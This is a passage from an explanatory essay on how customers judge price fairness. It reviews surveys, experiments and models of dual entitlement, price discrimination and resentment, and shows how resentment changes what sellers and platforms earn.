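The direction matches dual entitlement, but the effect is much smaller than the Canadian stories suggest. The share who objected was 61 percentage points higher for the shovels than for the lettuce, while in Snir and colleagues' study the reason for the increase shifts opinion by 11 points in the United States and 15 in Israel. Those figures are probably a better guide to how much the reason matters by itself, because Snir and colleagues changed only the reason, whereas the shovel and lettuce stories differ in other ways too. They may understate it, since a supply shortage isn't quite the same as a higher cost. But when Elias and colleagues mentioned production costs in some of their stories, acceptance of unregulated prices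 rose by only 4.7 points.

Rotemberg thinks the principle has deeper problems. Customers who find the shelves empty can't buy at the reference price either, yet people still think it fairer to keep the price down. He cites a survey by Frey and Pommerehne about 200 thirsty hikers and 100 bottles of water. In it, 76% of respondents thought it fair to serve the hikers in order of arrival, and 73% thought it unfair to allocate the bottles by raising the price.

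He also notes that a firm often can't recover its usual profit. When the cost in the running example rises to 60, the seller can earn at most 4,000, so it is unclear what price its entitlement justifies. Adding the full cost increase of 40 would raise the price to 100, and nobody in group A would buy.

Rotemberg proposes instead that customers want a firm to care about them at least a little, and get angry when its behaviour shows that it doesn't. They also feel regret when they could easily have bought something earlier on better terms. Keeping the price steady in a shortage spares most customers that regret, though a smaller number go without the product. This theory explains the hiker example less well, because half of the hikers get no water.

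Dual entitlement also explains little about how people judge a product that gets worse. Friedman and Toubia (2022), in *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, told 344 people about a yoga studio that had to stop holding indoor classes but kept its price. In one version, the classes moved online, the studio's costs stayed the same, and customers valued the classes $5 less. In the other, the classes moved outdoors, customers were just as happy, and costs fell by $5 per customer. On a nine-point scale from unfair to fair, people rated keeping the price 5.95 when the classes moved online and 6.57 when they moved outdoors. The online studio earned no more per customer than before, so people seem to be bothered by their own loss. The gap is modest, and both ratings are on the fair side of the scale.

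Friedman and Toubia then asked people about a university that cut tuition by 5% after moving online. They rated the cut 6.91 when the university said it was passing on savings and 6.00 when it said it was making up for the online classes. The difference was in the same direction in four follow-up studies. People therefore rate a price cut higher when the seller links it to costs.

### Guessing the seller's costs

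All of these stories tell people what the seller's costs are, which real customers rarely know. Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2019), in *Pricing under Fairness Concerns*, model buyers who have to guess. Their customers care about the *markup*, the price divided by the marginal cost. At a price of 60 and a cost of 20, the markup is 3. Write *M* for the markup that customers think they are paying. The quantity they buy at price *P* is

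P^(−ε) × F(M)^(ε − 1),

where ε, which is greater than 1, measures how sharply sales would fall with the price if fairness didn't matter, and F(M) is a fairness factor that shrinks as the perceived markup grows. People who think the markup is too high enjoy the product less and buy less of it.

Suppose the cost rises by 10%, from 20 to 22, and the seller raises the price by 10%, from 60 to 66. The true markup is still 3. If customers think that the cost has risen by only 5%, to 21, they see a markup of 66/21, or about 3.14, and buy less than they otherwise would. The seller anticipates this and raises the price by less than 10%. In the model, the seller would pass on the whole 10% if customers could see the cost or worked it out correctly from the price.

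The model offers an explanation for why people in the pandemic surveys judged unexplained price increases almost exactly as they judged increases due to demand. Without any information about costs, they seem to suspect a higher profit margin. The model would also help explain why inflation makes people angry. An earlier paper, *The Curse of Inflation* (Eyster, Madarasz and Michaillat, 2014), cites a survey by Shiller in which 85% of respondents said that seeing higher prices in the shops made them a little angry at someone. They usually blamed manufacturers, shop owners or businesses in general, and the cause they named most often was greed.

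In another survey, 362 people imagined that all pay and all prices had risen by 25%, including the price of an armchair they had planned to buy. The chair was as affordable as before, but 38% said they would be less likely to buy it. Eyster and colleagues think these respondents were reacting to what looked like a higher markup. The respondents could equally have been thinking in plain dollar amounts, as people did in the Canadian wage questions.

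### Opinions and purchases

The link between what people call unfair and what they buy is weaker than the surveys alone suggest. Urbany, Madden and Dickson (1989), in *All's not fair in pricing*, asked 40 US consumers by telephone about a 25-cent fee for using a cash machine. When the bank justified the fee by its costs, 58% thought it fair, compared with 29% when it didn't. Among those who thought the fee unfair, 52% said they would switch banks, compared with 35% of those who thought it fair. Eyster and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that unfairness drives customers away, but Urbany and colleagues found no significant relationship between judging the fee unfair and intending to switch, which is unsurprising with 40 people. Many respondents resented the fee but thought switching would be too much trouble. Others accepted the fee in principle but would leave because the charges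 would add up.

People will give up small sums to act on their views. In a follow-up to their survey, Elias and colleagues offered respondents an extra dollar if they let the researchers donate a dollar to an organisation that campaigns against price controls. Supporters of price controls were 25% more likely to refuse. *Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports* (Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2024) found that more than 75% of participants would pay to report sellers who had raised the price of protective equipment, even when other people were willing to buy at that price. However, participants could report a seller without anyone having to go without a mask.

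Firms behave as if customers might leave over unfair price increases. Researchers have asked more than 12,000 firms in 14 countries why they don't change prices more often, and in the typical survey the top answer was a tacit agreement with customers to keep prices stable, "perhaps out of fairness". Eyster and colleagues interviewed 31 French bakers, who raised the price of bread when the cost of flour, utilities or wages rose. They refused to raise it at weekends, in the tourist season or when a competitor was on holiday, because they thought customers would be angry and go elsewhere.

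Retailers may show similar restraint after natural disasters. Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues tracked 20 essential goods using US scanner and trucking data. They found that disasters made stockouts more likely and that a minority of retailers made the largest price increases. Laws against price gouging had no visible effect on the chance of a price hike. Fear of angry customers would explain why so many shops hold back, but the data can't rule out other motives.

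Customers can punish a seller by switching to an alternative only if one exists. One participant in the Which? focus groups had seen the price of a ride drop from £25 to £13 after a 20-minute wait, and had come to accept such price changes. Another complained of having "no choice but to buy it" because only one company provided the service.

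## Why raising a price for one group is judged differently

When a seller raises a price for everyone, customers can compare the new price with the one they are used to. When it raises the price for only one group, that group can also compare its price with what other people pay. Suppose the seller in the running example has been charging everyone 68, roughly the most profitable uniform price, and then switches to 60 for group A and 80 for group B. A member of group B now pays 12 more than before and 20 more than a member of group A. If the seller had raised everyone's price to 80, she would still pay 12 more than before, but nobody would pay less than her.

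Dual entitlement explains why she might resent the 12, because her price has gone up although the seller's costs haven't. It doesn't explain why she might resent the 20, because it considers only the firm and its customer, not other customers.

### Comparing prices with other customers

Xia, Monroe and Cox (2004), in *The price is unfair!*, reviewed the research on how people judge prices and drew nine propositions from it, several of them untested. They argue that whether a price difference seems unfair depends partly on how similar the two purchases are. A customer who pays more than someone else for the same product, from the same shop on the same day, sees no reason for the gap and feels entitled to the lower price. If the purchases differ in some obvious way, that difference seems to explain the gap. Airlines and hotels benefit from this when they attach restrictions to their cheaper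 seats and rooms.

Buyers are more likely to compare their price with what similar customers pay. A 40-year-old, for example, is less likely to compare her price with a pensioner's than with that of someone her own age, because people tend to think that children, students and pensioners may be entitled to different prices. Xia and colleagues expect that if a buyer knows what a similar customer pays, that price will matter more to her than the price she paid last time.

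Buyers also consider why the price is higher, and they tend to blame the seller unless something suggests another cause. A regular customer who trusts the seller may give it the benefit of the doubt or may see the higher price as a betrayal. Xia and colleagues cite an online study by Garbarino and Lee in which paying more than other people made shoppers doubt the seller's goodwill but not its competence. This may partly explain why Amazon's DVD test caused such anger, since the company seemed to be charging its loyal customers more.

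Culture also affects how much people care whether a friend or a stranger paid less. Bolton, Keh and Alba (2010), in *Culture and Marketplace Effects on Perceived Price Fairness*, asked 334 students in the United States and China to imagine buying a shirt and then seeing someone else in the same shirt, bought in the same store at the same time. In the American version, one had paid $39.95 and the other $29.95. Students in both countries rated their own price as less fair when they had paid more. The Americans reacted much the same whether the other person was a close friend or a stranger, while the Chinese students reacted more strongly to a friend's price than to a stranger's.

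The students who paid more than the other person also paid a higher price in absolute terms, so the overall result combines the effects of the comparison and the higher price. The difference between friends and strangers doesn't have this problem, because the two versions differed only in who the other person was.

People do not always judge a price or wage by what someone else got. In one of the Canadian surveys by Kahneman and colleagues, a photocopying shop pays its employee $9 an hour when similar workers nearby have become available for $7. Cutting the employee's wage to $7 seemed unfair to 83% of respondents, but 73% found it acceptable to pay a replacement $7 if the employee left. Many respondents made the same distinction between a sitting tenant and a new one. People apparently think a newcomer has no claim to the previous person's terms, though the newcomer might feel entitled to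 them if the two worked side by side.

### Inequity aversion

Economists have a simple model of people who care how they are doing compared with others. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that a person who receives *x* while somebody else receives *y* has a utility of

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

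In the running example, one customer from each group is willing to pay 90. The group A customer pays 60 and gets a surplus of 30. The group B customer pays 80 and gets a surplus of 10, which is 20 less, so her utility is 10 − 20α. The gap makes her less happy with the purchase, but she is still better off buying. If she refused, she would get no surplus while the group A customer still got 30, and her utility would be −30α.

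The model can explain a refusal to buy only if the customer compares herself with the seller. The seller earns 60 on the sale, 50 more than she gains, so her utility is 10 − 50α. If α is more than 0.2, she would rather not buy, since not buying leaves both sides with nothing. People do behave like this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. In a version that Kahneman and colleagues ran, most participants were willing to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10.

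Another possibility is that customers object to unequal prices themselves, whatever they do to anyone's total gains. An experiment described below supports this.

### Tenants and grocers

The Canadian surveys also included several stories in which a firm charges some customers more than others. In one, a landlord is about to renew a lease when he hears that his tenant's new job is near the house, which gives the tenant a good reason to stay. He then raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 respondents, 91% called this unfair. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people are especially offended when a seller deliberately exploits one person's dependence on it.

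In one survey question, a grocery chain has no competitor in one community and charges 5% more there on average than elsewhere, though its costs and sales are the same. Of 101 respondents, 76% thought this unfair. The answers didn't change significantly when the price difference was 10% or 15%, so respondents seem to have been judging the reason for the difference rather than its size. Staples did something similar when it withheld online discounts from customers who lived far from a rival's store.

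People were more tolerant of a price difference that came from costs. When a landlord charged more for apartments in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more to build, 62% found this acceptable. But the extra cost has to come from what the customer is paying for. Respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for losing other income.

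More people condemned the landlord (91%) than the hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels (82%), but the stories differ in too many other ways to conclude that people judge singling out one customer more harshly than raising the price for everyone. The tenant pays another $480 a year for his home, while the shovel buyer pays another $5 once. The tenant's story also doesn't mention any other tenants, so it doesn't show how people react when others pay less. In the grocery story, where other customers do pay less, a smaller share objected than in the shovel story.

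### Holding the amount constant

To test whether targeting itself matters, researchers have to keep the amount the same and change only who pays it, or when. *Dynamic Pricing and Consumer Fairness Perceptions* (Haws and Bearden, 2006) reports three studies comparing price differences between sellers, between customers, over time and in auctions. People considered it especially unfair to pay more than another customer for the same product from the same seller at the same time. Price differences between products, between sellers or over time bothered them less.

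Haws and Bearden also found that people judged price changes over a very short period to be more unfair than changes over a longer one, according to *Feeling ripped off?* (2006), a press summary of the research. This fits the idea that similarity matters, because purchases an hour apart are more alike than purchases a month apart. Buyers were also more satisfied when they had helped set the price, as in an auction, whatever the price was.

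In experiments by Laurence Ashworth and Lindsay McShane, described by Smith School of Business, customers felt disrespected when they learned that somebody else had paid less at the same store. They minded less if the other person had found the lower price at a different store or in an auction. Feeling disrespected may therefore explain why the same shop matters. Rotemberg's theory that customers want a firm to care about them would predict the same result.

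All of these studies asked people for their opinions, but *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) gave online participants real money to spend in a market where nobody's price went up. Participants received 100 coins and could buy a good worth 150 coins to them from either of two stores, each run by another participant. Both stores would charge them 100 coins, but one sold the good to some other customers for 50. When participants had one purchase to make, 86% chose the store with a single price and 9% chose the store with the discount.

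In a longer version with four rounds, participants paid 10 coins to switch stores. Both stores charged 100 coins until the participant's current store introduced a discount for others. Of 96 participants, 40% then paid to switch and stayed at the other store, while 47% never switched. The study's model assumes that a customer who stays loses the equivalent of γ coins for every coin by which others pay less. The price gap is 50 coins and switching costs 10, so anyone who leaves to avoid the gap must have a γ of at least 0.2, meaning that each coin others save bothers her at least as much as losing a fifth of a coin.

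These participants didn't know whom the discount was for. In a further study, participants were told that it went only to people with 50 coins, who couldn't otherwise have bought the good, and about a third still paid to leave. It made no difference whether the poorer participants had less money by chance or because they had done worse at a task. Hardly anyone paid to move to a store that was helping poorer customers. More were willing to do so once they knew that their purchases would affect whether the store kept the discount, but even then, more people paid to avoid such stores than to join them.

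The stakes were tiny, since 10 coins were worth only 3 cents, and people might accept a price gap if avoiding it cost them several dollars. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than the surveys that price gaps matter by themselves. These participants lost nothing when the discount was introduced, and Fehr–Schmidt inequity aversion gives them no reason to pay to leave.

### Which price gaps people accept

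Customers already face many price differences, and some of these are popular. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports two representative surveys of Dutch adults. In the first, in April 2016, 1,233 people read that web shops can use data about visitors to adjust prices, so two people on the same site at the same time may see different prices for the same product. More than 80% found this unacceptable and unfair to some extent, and 72% leaned towards a ban on a seven-point scale.

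About 65% still objected when the researchers described the practice as a discount, and it hardly mattered whether the discount went to the respondents or to others. Students in the shirt experiment did think a price fairer when they were the ones paying less, but they were rating the price they had paid, while the Dutch respondents were rating a practice. The discount in the Dutch question also depended on a person's online behaviour, such as the websites they had visited, so some respondents may have been objecting to the tracking.

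In the second survey, in November 2016, 1,202 people rated 15 specific practices from 1 to 7. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius calculated the "net acceptability" of each practice by subtracting the percentage of people who rated it 1 or 2 from the percentage who rated it 6 or 7. The table shows eight of the practices.

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty-card holders | +32% |
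| Student discount | +27% |
| Discount for buying five bottles of soda | +17% |
| DVD more expensive in the Netherlands than in Kenya | −4% |
| Market vendor asks less from people who look poor | −22% |
| Supermarket charges more in a street with very high rents | −48% |
| McDonald's charges more at an airport, though its costs are no higher | −58% |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75% |

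People accept student and loyalty-card discounts, so they don't reject group pricing on principle. BCG Henderson Institute's *Solving the Paradox of Fair Prices* (2022), based on a consultancy's survey of 13,000 people in eight countries, reports that most societies also consider lower prices for seniors fair. Poverty seems to be a less accepted reason for a discount, at least when a vendor judges it from someone's appearance. A student card shows who qualifies, so the vendor doesn't have to guess.

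The reaction to the supermarket in the expensive street is harder to explain. Its prices follow its costs, which should make them acceptable, and most of the Canadians accepted a higher rent for the building with the costly foundation. Perhaps respondents saw a foundation as part of the apartment but did not see a shop's rent as part of the groceries. The surveys were also done 30 years apart in different countries, so the reason could be something else.

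Older people, women and people with less education were less accepting of the 15 practices overall. People with higher incomes were slightly more accepting, although sellers would presumably charge them more. They may care less about paying extra, or appreciate that higher prices keep seats and holiday cottages available.

Recent American evidence is less one-sided. In a 2026 poll of 2,000 people by the market-research firm Talker Research, 37% thought personalized pricing less fair than fixed pricing, 30% thought it could be fairer and 33% saw no difference. Respondents compared two systems and could give a neutral answer, whereas the Dutch question described only the unequal prices. Yet 66% of the Americans said they would stop shopping at a retailer that charged them more than someone else because of their personal data. Evidently, some of them object to personalized prices only when they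 imagine paying more themselves.

The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate power, found much stronger feelings in focus groups that April. Participants tended to believe that "the price should be the price" and rejected charging people according to what they were willing to pay. They also worried that this would lead to discrimination by race, age and class. The organisation was looking for effective ways to talk about the issue, so its account may stress the answers that suit its campaign.

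### When an algorithm sets the price

In experiments by Nofar Duani, Alix Barasch and Vicki Morwitz, people disliked price gaps based on demographics less when an algorithm set the prices than when a person did, as described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024). In one experiment, more than 350 people imagined shopping for insurance and reading that the insurer's prices depended on traits such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some read that a sales manager set the prices, and others that an automated algorithm did. Those who read about the algorithm thought the prices fairer and were more likely to say they would buy.

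Barasch's explanation is that people feel less judged by an algorithm and don't think it is trying to exploit them. If she is right, people object to price gaps partly because of what a person must have thought of them in order to charge them more. Columbia Business School reports that there were four studies, each with between 276 and 469 participants. The algorithm's advantage disappeared when prices depended on time or demand, and also when the aim was to charge disadvantaged customers less.

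Researchers disagree about whether algorithms make consumers more accepting of prices that change with demand. UNSW BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?*, a business school's account of research on travel companies, reports that Choi and colleagues analysed nearly 900 tweets and ran four experiments. They found that consumers generally viewed dynamic pricing more favourably when an algorithm set the prices, because they thought the algorithm was unbiased and not trying to take advantage of them. Findings may differ because the studies covered different products, since Choi thinks people prefer algorithms for objective tasks and practical purchases.

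The kind of algorithm also seems to matter. Mamen and Hem (2025), in *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms*, asked 600 fans of English Premier League football about dynamic pricing. The fans thought human-designed algorithms were fairer than AI-driven ones, largely because the AI seemed less transparent. This doesn't conflict with the insurance experiment, which compared an algorithm with a manager, not another algorithm. But a seller can't assume people will forgive an AI system as readily as they would a simple formula.

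Erlei and colleagues tested the question with real purchases. They told some participants that a store's manager had chosen the discount for other customers, and others that the manager had installed a pricing algorithm without being able to predict what it would do. When the manager chose the discount, 37% paid to leave the store, compared with 30% when the algorithm did. One statistical test found a difference between the two groups' responses, but another, which compared purchases from the discounting store, did not. Customers might resent a manager's decision slightly more, but many also paid to avoid unequal prices that nobody had intended.

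Blaming the algorithm can also backfire once customers suspect discrimination. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although she had the better credit score. An Apple representative told her that the company wasn't discriminating and that it was "just the algorithm". Other customers reported similar experiences, and New York's financial regulator investigated. It found that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had not discriminated by sex.

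### What people are objecting to

Raising a price for one group is judged more harshly than giving another group a discount, partly because losses hurt more than missed gains. In the Dutch surveys, people generally preferred practices described as discounts to those described as higher prices. But changing the description reduced the share who objected to online price discrimination only from about 80% to 65%, so something else must account for most of the objection.

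Secrecy is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit every case. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that more of the Dutch respondents worried about price adjustments they wouldn't notice (65%) than about paying more than others (56%). Almost 80% wanted web stores to be required to tell customers about such pricing. But people also dislike the openly higher price of holiday cottages during school holidays, and they like loyalty cards even though customers rarely know what discounts other cardholders get.

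Whether customers have a choice seems to matter more. Anyone can buy five bottles of soda or sign up for a loyalty card, but a passenger who has gone through airport security can't walk to a cheaper restaurant, and the tenant with the new job can't easily move. Customers who choose their own group also have less reason to feel judged. The supermarket in the expensive street is an exception here too, since its customers could go to another shop.

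People also care about who profits. In another Canadian story, a store finds one more of a sold-out popular doll the week before Christmas and auctions it to the highest bidder. 74% thought this unfair when the store kept the money, but only 21% did when the proceeds went to UNICEF, although the buyer would presumably pay just as much. A good cause doesn't seem to help as much when customers pay different prices, given how many of Erlei's participants walked away from a discount for the poor.

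Erlei's participants faced none of the other problems. Their own price hadn't risen, they could see both prices, and they could switch to another store for a small fee. Between 30% and 40% left anyway, so a comparison with other customers is enough by itself to drive some people away. But nearly half stayed, and the comparison doesn't fully explain surveys in which 80% or 90% object. Nearly everyone disapproved of the tenant's landlord without any comparison, probably because he was exploiting someone who had nowhere else to go.

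Economists reply that people are inconsistent, because every discount for one group is a surcharge for everybody else. The seller in the running example could post a price of 80 and give group A 20 off, or post 60 and add 20 for group B, and each customer would pay the same either way. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Zhang (2026) gave the usual defence of price discrimination, that charging some customers more lets others pay less.

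Whether that helps customers overall depends on the single price everyone would otherwise have paid. When the seller moves from a single price of 68 to 60 for group A and 80 for group B, about 83 members of group A who wouldn't pay 68 start buying, but about 83 members of group B stop. If the seller posts 80 as the regular price and advertises a discount for group A, group B's customers are right to be suspicious, because the regular price has risen by 12. They would find the increase hard to spot if they had never seen the price of 68.

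But a seller can give one group a discount without raising the price for everyone else. In Erlei's experiment, the regular price stayed at 100 coins, so the discount didn't make anyone else pay more. A business with empty seats or spare stock can do the same by offering a discount to students who otherwise wouldn't buy. Customers usually can't tell whether a discount has raised the regular price, and the economists' point that discounts and surcharges are equivalent gives them a reason to distrust both kinds of discount.

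## How perceived unfairness changes what a seller earns

Some customers will leave a store that charges other people less, as many of Erlei's participants did. A seller that expects this has a reason to narrow its price gaps even where no law requires it. How far it narrows them depends on whether customers find out about the gaps, how strongly they react, and how much each lost sale costs.

### Adding resentment to demand

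Write pH for the higher price, pL for the lower one, and γ for the strength of resentment. A customer who faces the higher price acts as if it were

pH + γ × (pH − pL).

She still pays only pH, but she buys only if her valuation is at least this larger amount. *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms* (Su and Li, 2026) adapts this formula from Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. The important change is that she can now avoid the bad feeling by not buying, which she couldn't do in the original model.

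Suppose γ is 0.25 in the running example and the seller keeps its prices of 60 and 80. Members of group B act as if their price were 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 85. The share who buy falls from 42.9% to 39.3%, so the seller loses about 36 sales, each with a margin of 60, and total profit falls from 41,714 to 39,571. The most profitable uniform price, 68.33, would cause no resentment because everybody would pay the same, and the seller would earn 40,048. Group pricing therefore earns 476 less than the uniform price, whereas it would earn 1,667 more if group B did not resent the gap.

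At prices of 60 and 80, profit is 41,714 − 8,571γ, so the pair does worse than the uniform price once γ is above about 0.19. But a seller that knows about the resentment wouldn't keep those prices. It would choose both prices to maximize

1,000 × [(pL − 20) × (100 − pL)/100 + (pH − 20) × (140 − 1.25pH + 0.25pL)/140].

Group A's price now affects sales to both groups. Raising it loses some buyers in group A but wins back some in group B, because the gap shrinks. At the best prices, a tiny change in either one makes no difference to profit, which gives

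pH = 66 + 0.1 × pL and pL = 58.2 + 0.089 × pH.

The solution is about 64.7 for group A and 72.5 for group B.

| Prices for A and B | Gap | Profit if γ = 0 | Profit if γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 20 | 41,714 | 39,571 |
| 64.7 and 72.5 | 7.8 | 41,090 | 40,360 |
| 68.33 for both | 0 | 40,048 | 40,048 |

So the seller cuts the gap by more than half without any rule. It still earns slightly more than it would with a uniform price, but resentment has removed about four-fifths of the gain from group pricing.

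Group A bears part of the cost. Its price rises by 4.7 and its consumer surplus falls from 8,000 to about 6,240, only because group B minds the discount. Group B's surplus rises from 12,857 to about 15,360, even after subtracting its buyers' remaining resentment.

If γ is large enough, the seller gives up on group pricing. Suppose it charges everybody 68.33 and considers raising group B's price by 1. It would gain about 512 from the people who still buy and lose about 345 on those who find the new price too high. Resentment would cost it another 345γ. The increase is worthwhile only if γ is below about 0.48.

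### Measuring the reaction in a laboratory

*Behavioral Constraints on Pricing* (Leibbrandt 2016, journal version 2020) describes an experiment with 645 participants and real goods. Each participant received 28 Australian dollars and bid for ten goods in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which gives people a reason to bid what a good is worth to them. Most participants then became customers and the rest sellers, usually with two customers each. The sellers saw their customers' earlier bids, offered each customer a price for each good, and earned a commission on sales.

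When two customers valued a good differently, sellers charged them different prices 77% of the time if each customer saw only their own price, and 33.7% of the time if they saw both prices. When both prices were visible, sellers also charged the customer with the lower valuation at least a dollar more than he had bid in 64% of cases, up from 36%. The seller in the running example makes a milder increase when it raises group A's price to 64.7.

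The sellers were right to be careful, because customers bought less often when they saw that someone else was offered a lower price. Among customers who could see both prices and whose own price was below their bid, 53.7% bought if the other customer faced the same price, but only 41.1% did if the other customer's price was lower. The drop was about as large, from 53.1% to 39.2%, among customers who could also see the other person's bid. Those customers didn't have to guess from the price how much the other person valued the good, which suggests that the drop didn't come mainly from customers taking the lower price as a sign that the good wasn't worth much. Sellers who charged different prices earned about 54 cents more per round than other sellers when prices were private, but no more than them when customers and sellers both knew that prices were visible.

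Leibbrandt's estimates allow a rough guess at γ. Among customers who knew the other customer's price and bid, each extra dollar on their own price lowered the chance of a sale by 2.45 percentage points. Each dollar by which the other customer's price was lower than theirs reduced it by a further 1.13 points. The ratio of the two effects puts γ at about 0.46, close to the level at which the seller in the running example would charge a single price. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The experiment also showed the other person's price on the screen next to the customer's own, which few shops do.

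Some customers liked paying less than somebody else. When a good cost more than they had bid, 23.8% bought it anyway if the other customer's price was even higher, compared with 11.5% if the prices were the same. When the good cost less than their bid, paying less than the other customer made little difference.

Even a small effect of this kind could matter to a seller. Suppose members of group A act as if their price were lower by a tenth of the gap, or 58 instead of 60. Twenty more of them buy, and the seller gains 800. The seller earned 476 less with the original prices than with the uniform price, so this gain more than makes up the difference. Su and Li doubt that a seller can count on this, because people often credit themselves for a good deal.

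Competition weakened the reaction. In Leibbrandt's version with two sellers, customers bought from the cheaper one in 269 of 277 cases. When customers could see each other's prices, only three purchases went to a more expensive seller that charged both customers the same. Erlei's participants paid to avoid unequal prices, but only a few cents, so people may punish a price gap mainly when it costs them very little.

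### Lost sales in the field

Shoppers spending their own money also react to prices they think are unfair. Anderson and Simester (2008), in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, analysed a large field test at a mail-order company that charged more for larger sizes of women's clothes. Customers who needed the larger sizes reacted badly to paying more than customers who bought small ones, and further investigation suggested they thought the premium was unfair. The premium cut gross profit by 6% to 8%.

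In Anderson and Simester's catalogue tests, the company generally sends randomly chosen customers versions of a catalogue that differ only in the prices or how it presents them (*Price Cues and Customer Price Knowledge*, 2008). Any systematic difference in orders must then come from that change.

Lower profit alone doesn't prove that customers felt resentment, because a price that is simply too high also loses sales. The evidence that customers saw the prices as unfair comes from the researchers' further investigation. The company had a possible cost justification, since larger clothes use more fabric, but that apparently didn't satisfy customers. In the running example, prices of 60 and 80 would earn 6% to 8% less than the uniform price if γ were about 0.5, which is close to the rough laboratory figure, though the two markets have little else in common.

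Resentment can also reduce later purchases, an effect the formula leaves out. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a 28-month randomized experiment with more than 50,000 customers. Customers who saw the retailer charge less for a product they had already bought made fewer purchases afterwards. The effect was largest among the retailer's most valuable customers, who had bought recently and paid the highest prices.

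According to Time magazine, one catalogue offered average discounts of 62% and another offered 34%. Among customers who had previously paid full price, those who received the catalogue with the deeper discounts placed nearly 15% fewer orders than those who received the other, and 34% of them ordered nothing, compared with 27% of the other group.

Anger is not the only possible reason. Time suggests that some shoppers take a big discount as a sign of poor quality, and others may have started waiting for the next sale. These customers were also comparing prices at different times, whereas price discrimination between groups means charging different prices at the same time. Haws and Bearden found that people mind price differences over time less than differences between customers, so a gap of the same size between groups might cost a seller more.

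### Platforms that also earn from sellers

Some large platforms seem to take complaints about unequal prices seriously, while others mostly ignore them. Su and Li suggest that the difference depends on where a platform's money comes from. A food-delivery app, for example, charges diners a fee and takes a commission from restaurants. If a diner leaves because somebody else pays a lower fee, the app loses both the fee and the commission.

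Suppose the seller in the running example is a platform that also collects 20 from a supplier on every sale, which cancels out its cost of 20. Without resentment, the formula (b + c)/2 gives prices of 50 and 70, so the gap is still 20. If γ is 0.25, the best prices are about 55.5 and 61.5. The gap is 6.1, compared with 7.8 for a seller with no commission. If the platform collected 90 on each sale, it would do best to charge both groups the same price.

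Su and Li's own model is more general because the platform chooses the commission too, and a higher commission drives some suppliers away. They find that the price gap is a constant plus T × f, where f is the commission and

T = −2γ/(4 + 4γ − γ²).

If γ is zero, so is T, and the commission doesn't affect the gap. If γ is 0.25, each extra unit of commission narrows the gap by about 0.1. T moves closer to zero if the customers who pay less enjoy their advantage. T moves further from zero if a larger share of customers faces the higher price, as long as this doesn't weaken their resentment.

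The companies that Su and Li discuss fit this only loosely. Takeaway.com charges all diners the same fee, while US lawmakers have accused Uber Eats of tailoring prices. Su and Li argue that Takeaway.com earns more from restaurants because it lists small ones that depend on it for visibility. However, the delivery commissions they cite overlap, at 20% to 25% for Takeaway.com and about 15% to 30% for Uber Eats.

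They also compare Booking.com with Expedia, which charges hotels a higher average commission. They cite Booking.com's price changes, which are about 22% faster, as evidence that it discriminates more, but frequent changes could just be dynamic pricing. A third case is Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform that began answering complaints about unfair prices in 2020, when its number of loyal members tripled. Regulators' interest in such pricing could also explain that.

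Su and Li also simulate a ban on unequal prices. The ban raises total surplus whenever customers can see and resent the price gap, but it benefits only the customers who were paying the higher price, at the expense of everyone else. If resentment is strong enough, the platform charges a single price anyway and the ban changes nothing.

### When customers can't see the gap

Customers can't resent a price gap that they don't know about or suspect. If γ is 0.25, prices of 60 and 80 earn more than the uniform price as long as fewer than about 78% of group B find out what group A pays. If γ is 0.5, that threshold falls to about 39%. The real share may often be much lower, since more than half of the Dutch respondents in 2016 thought they had never encountered a personalized price.

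This gives sellers a reason to hide their prices, for example by sending personal coupons instead of changing the listed price. In the running example, a seller that hid the gap completely would earn 41,714 instead of 40,360, so it would pay up to 1,354 to hide it.

In *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation*, Allender, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2021) used a model and an experiment to study sellers who hide what other customers pay. In the model, hiding prices can be profitable even if customers know the seller is doing it on purpose and adjust their guesses about what others pay. In the experiment, either the researchers or the participants' decisions determined whether prices were hidden. When prices were visible, sellers had to charge less because buyers resented paying more than others. Hiding prices weakened this comparison and let sellers charge more.

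But Allender and colleagues also found that the seller's profit margin bothered buyers more when they couldn't compare their prices with other people's. Bertini, Buehler and Halbheer (2017) model that kind of resentment in *Creating and Sharing Surplus when Consumer Entitlement Matters*. In their model, a customer feels entitled to a share e of the surplus, which is her valuation minus the seller's cost. If she receives a smaller share, she suffers a loss of λ times the shortfall.

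Suppose a customer values a product at 100, it costs 20 to supply, she feels entitled to half the surplus, and λ, which scales her loss from unfairness, is 20. The most she will pay is 92. At that price she keeps 8 of the surplus of 80, or a tenth, which is 0.4 less than the share she feels entitled to. Her loss from unfairness is 20 × 0.4 = 8, which cancels her gain. The seller can't avoid this by hiding what other people pay. If customers underestimate its costs, it can earn more by proving the true figure, but in the model they ignore a statement they can't check.

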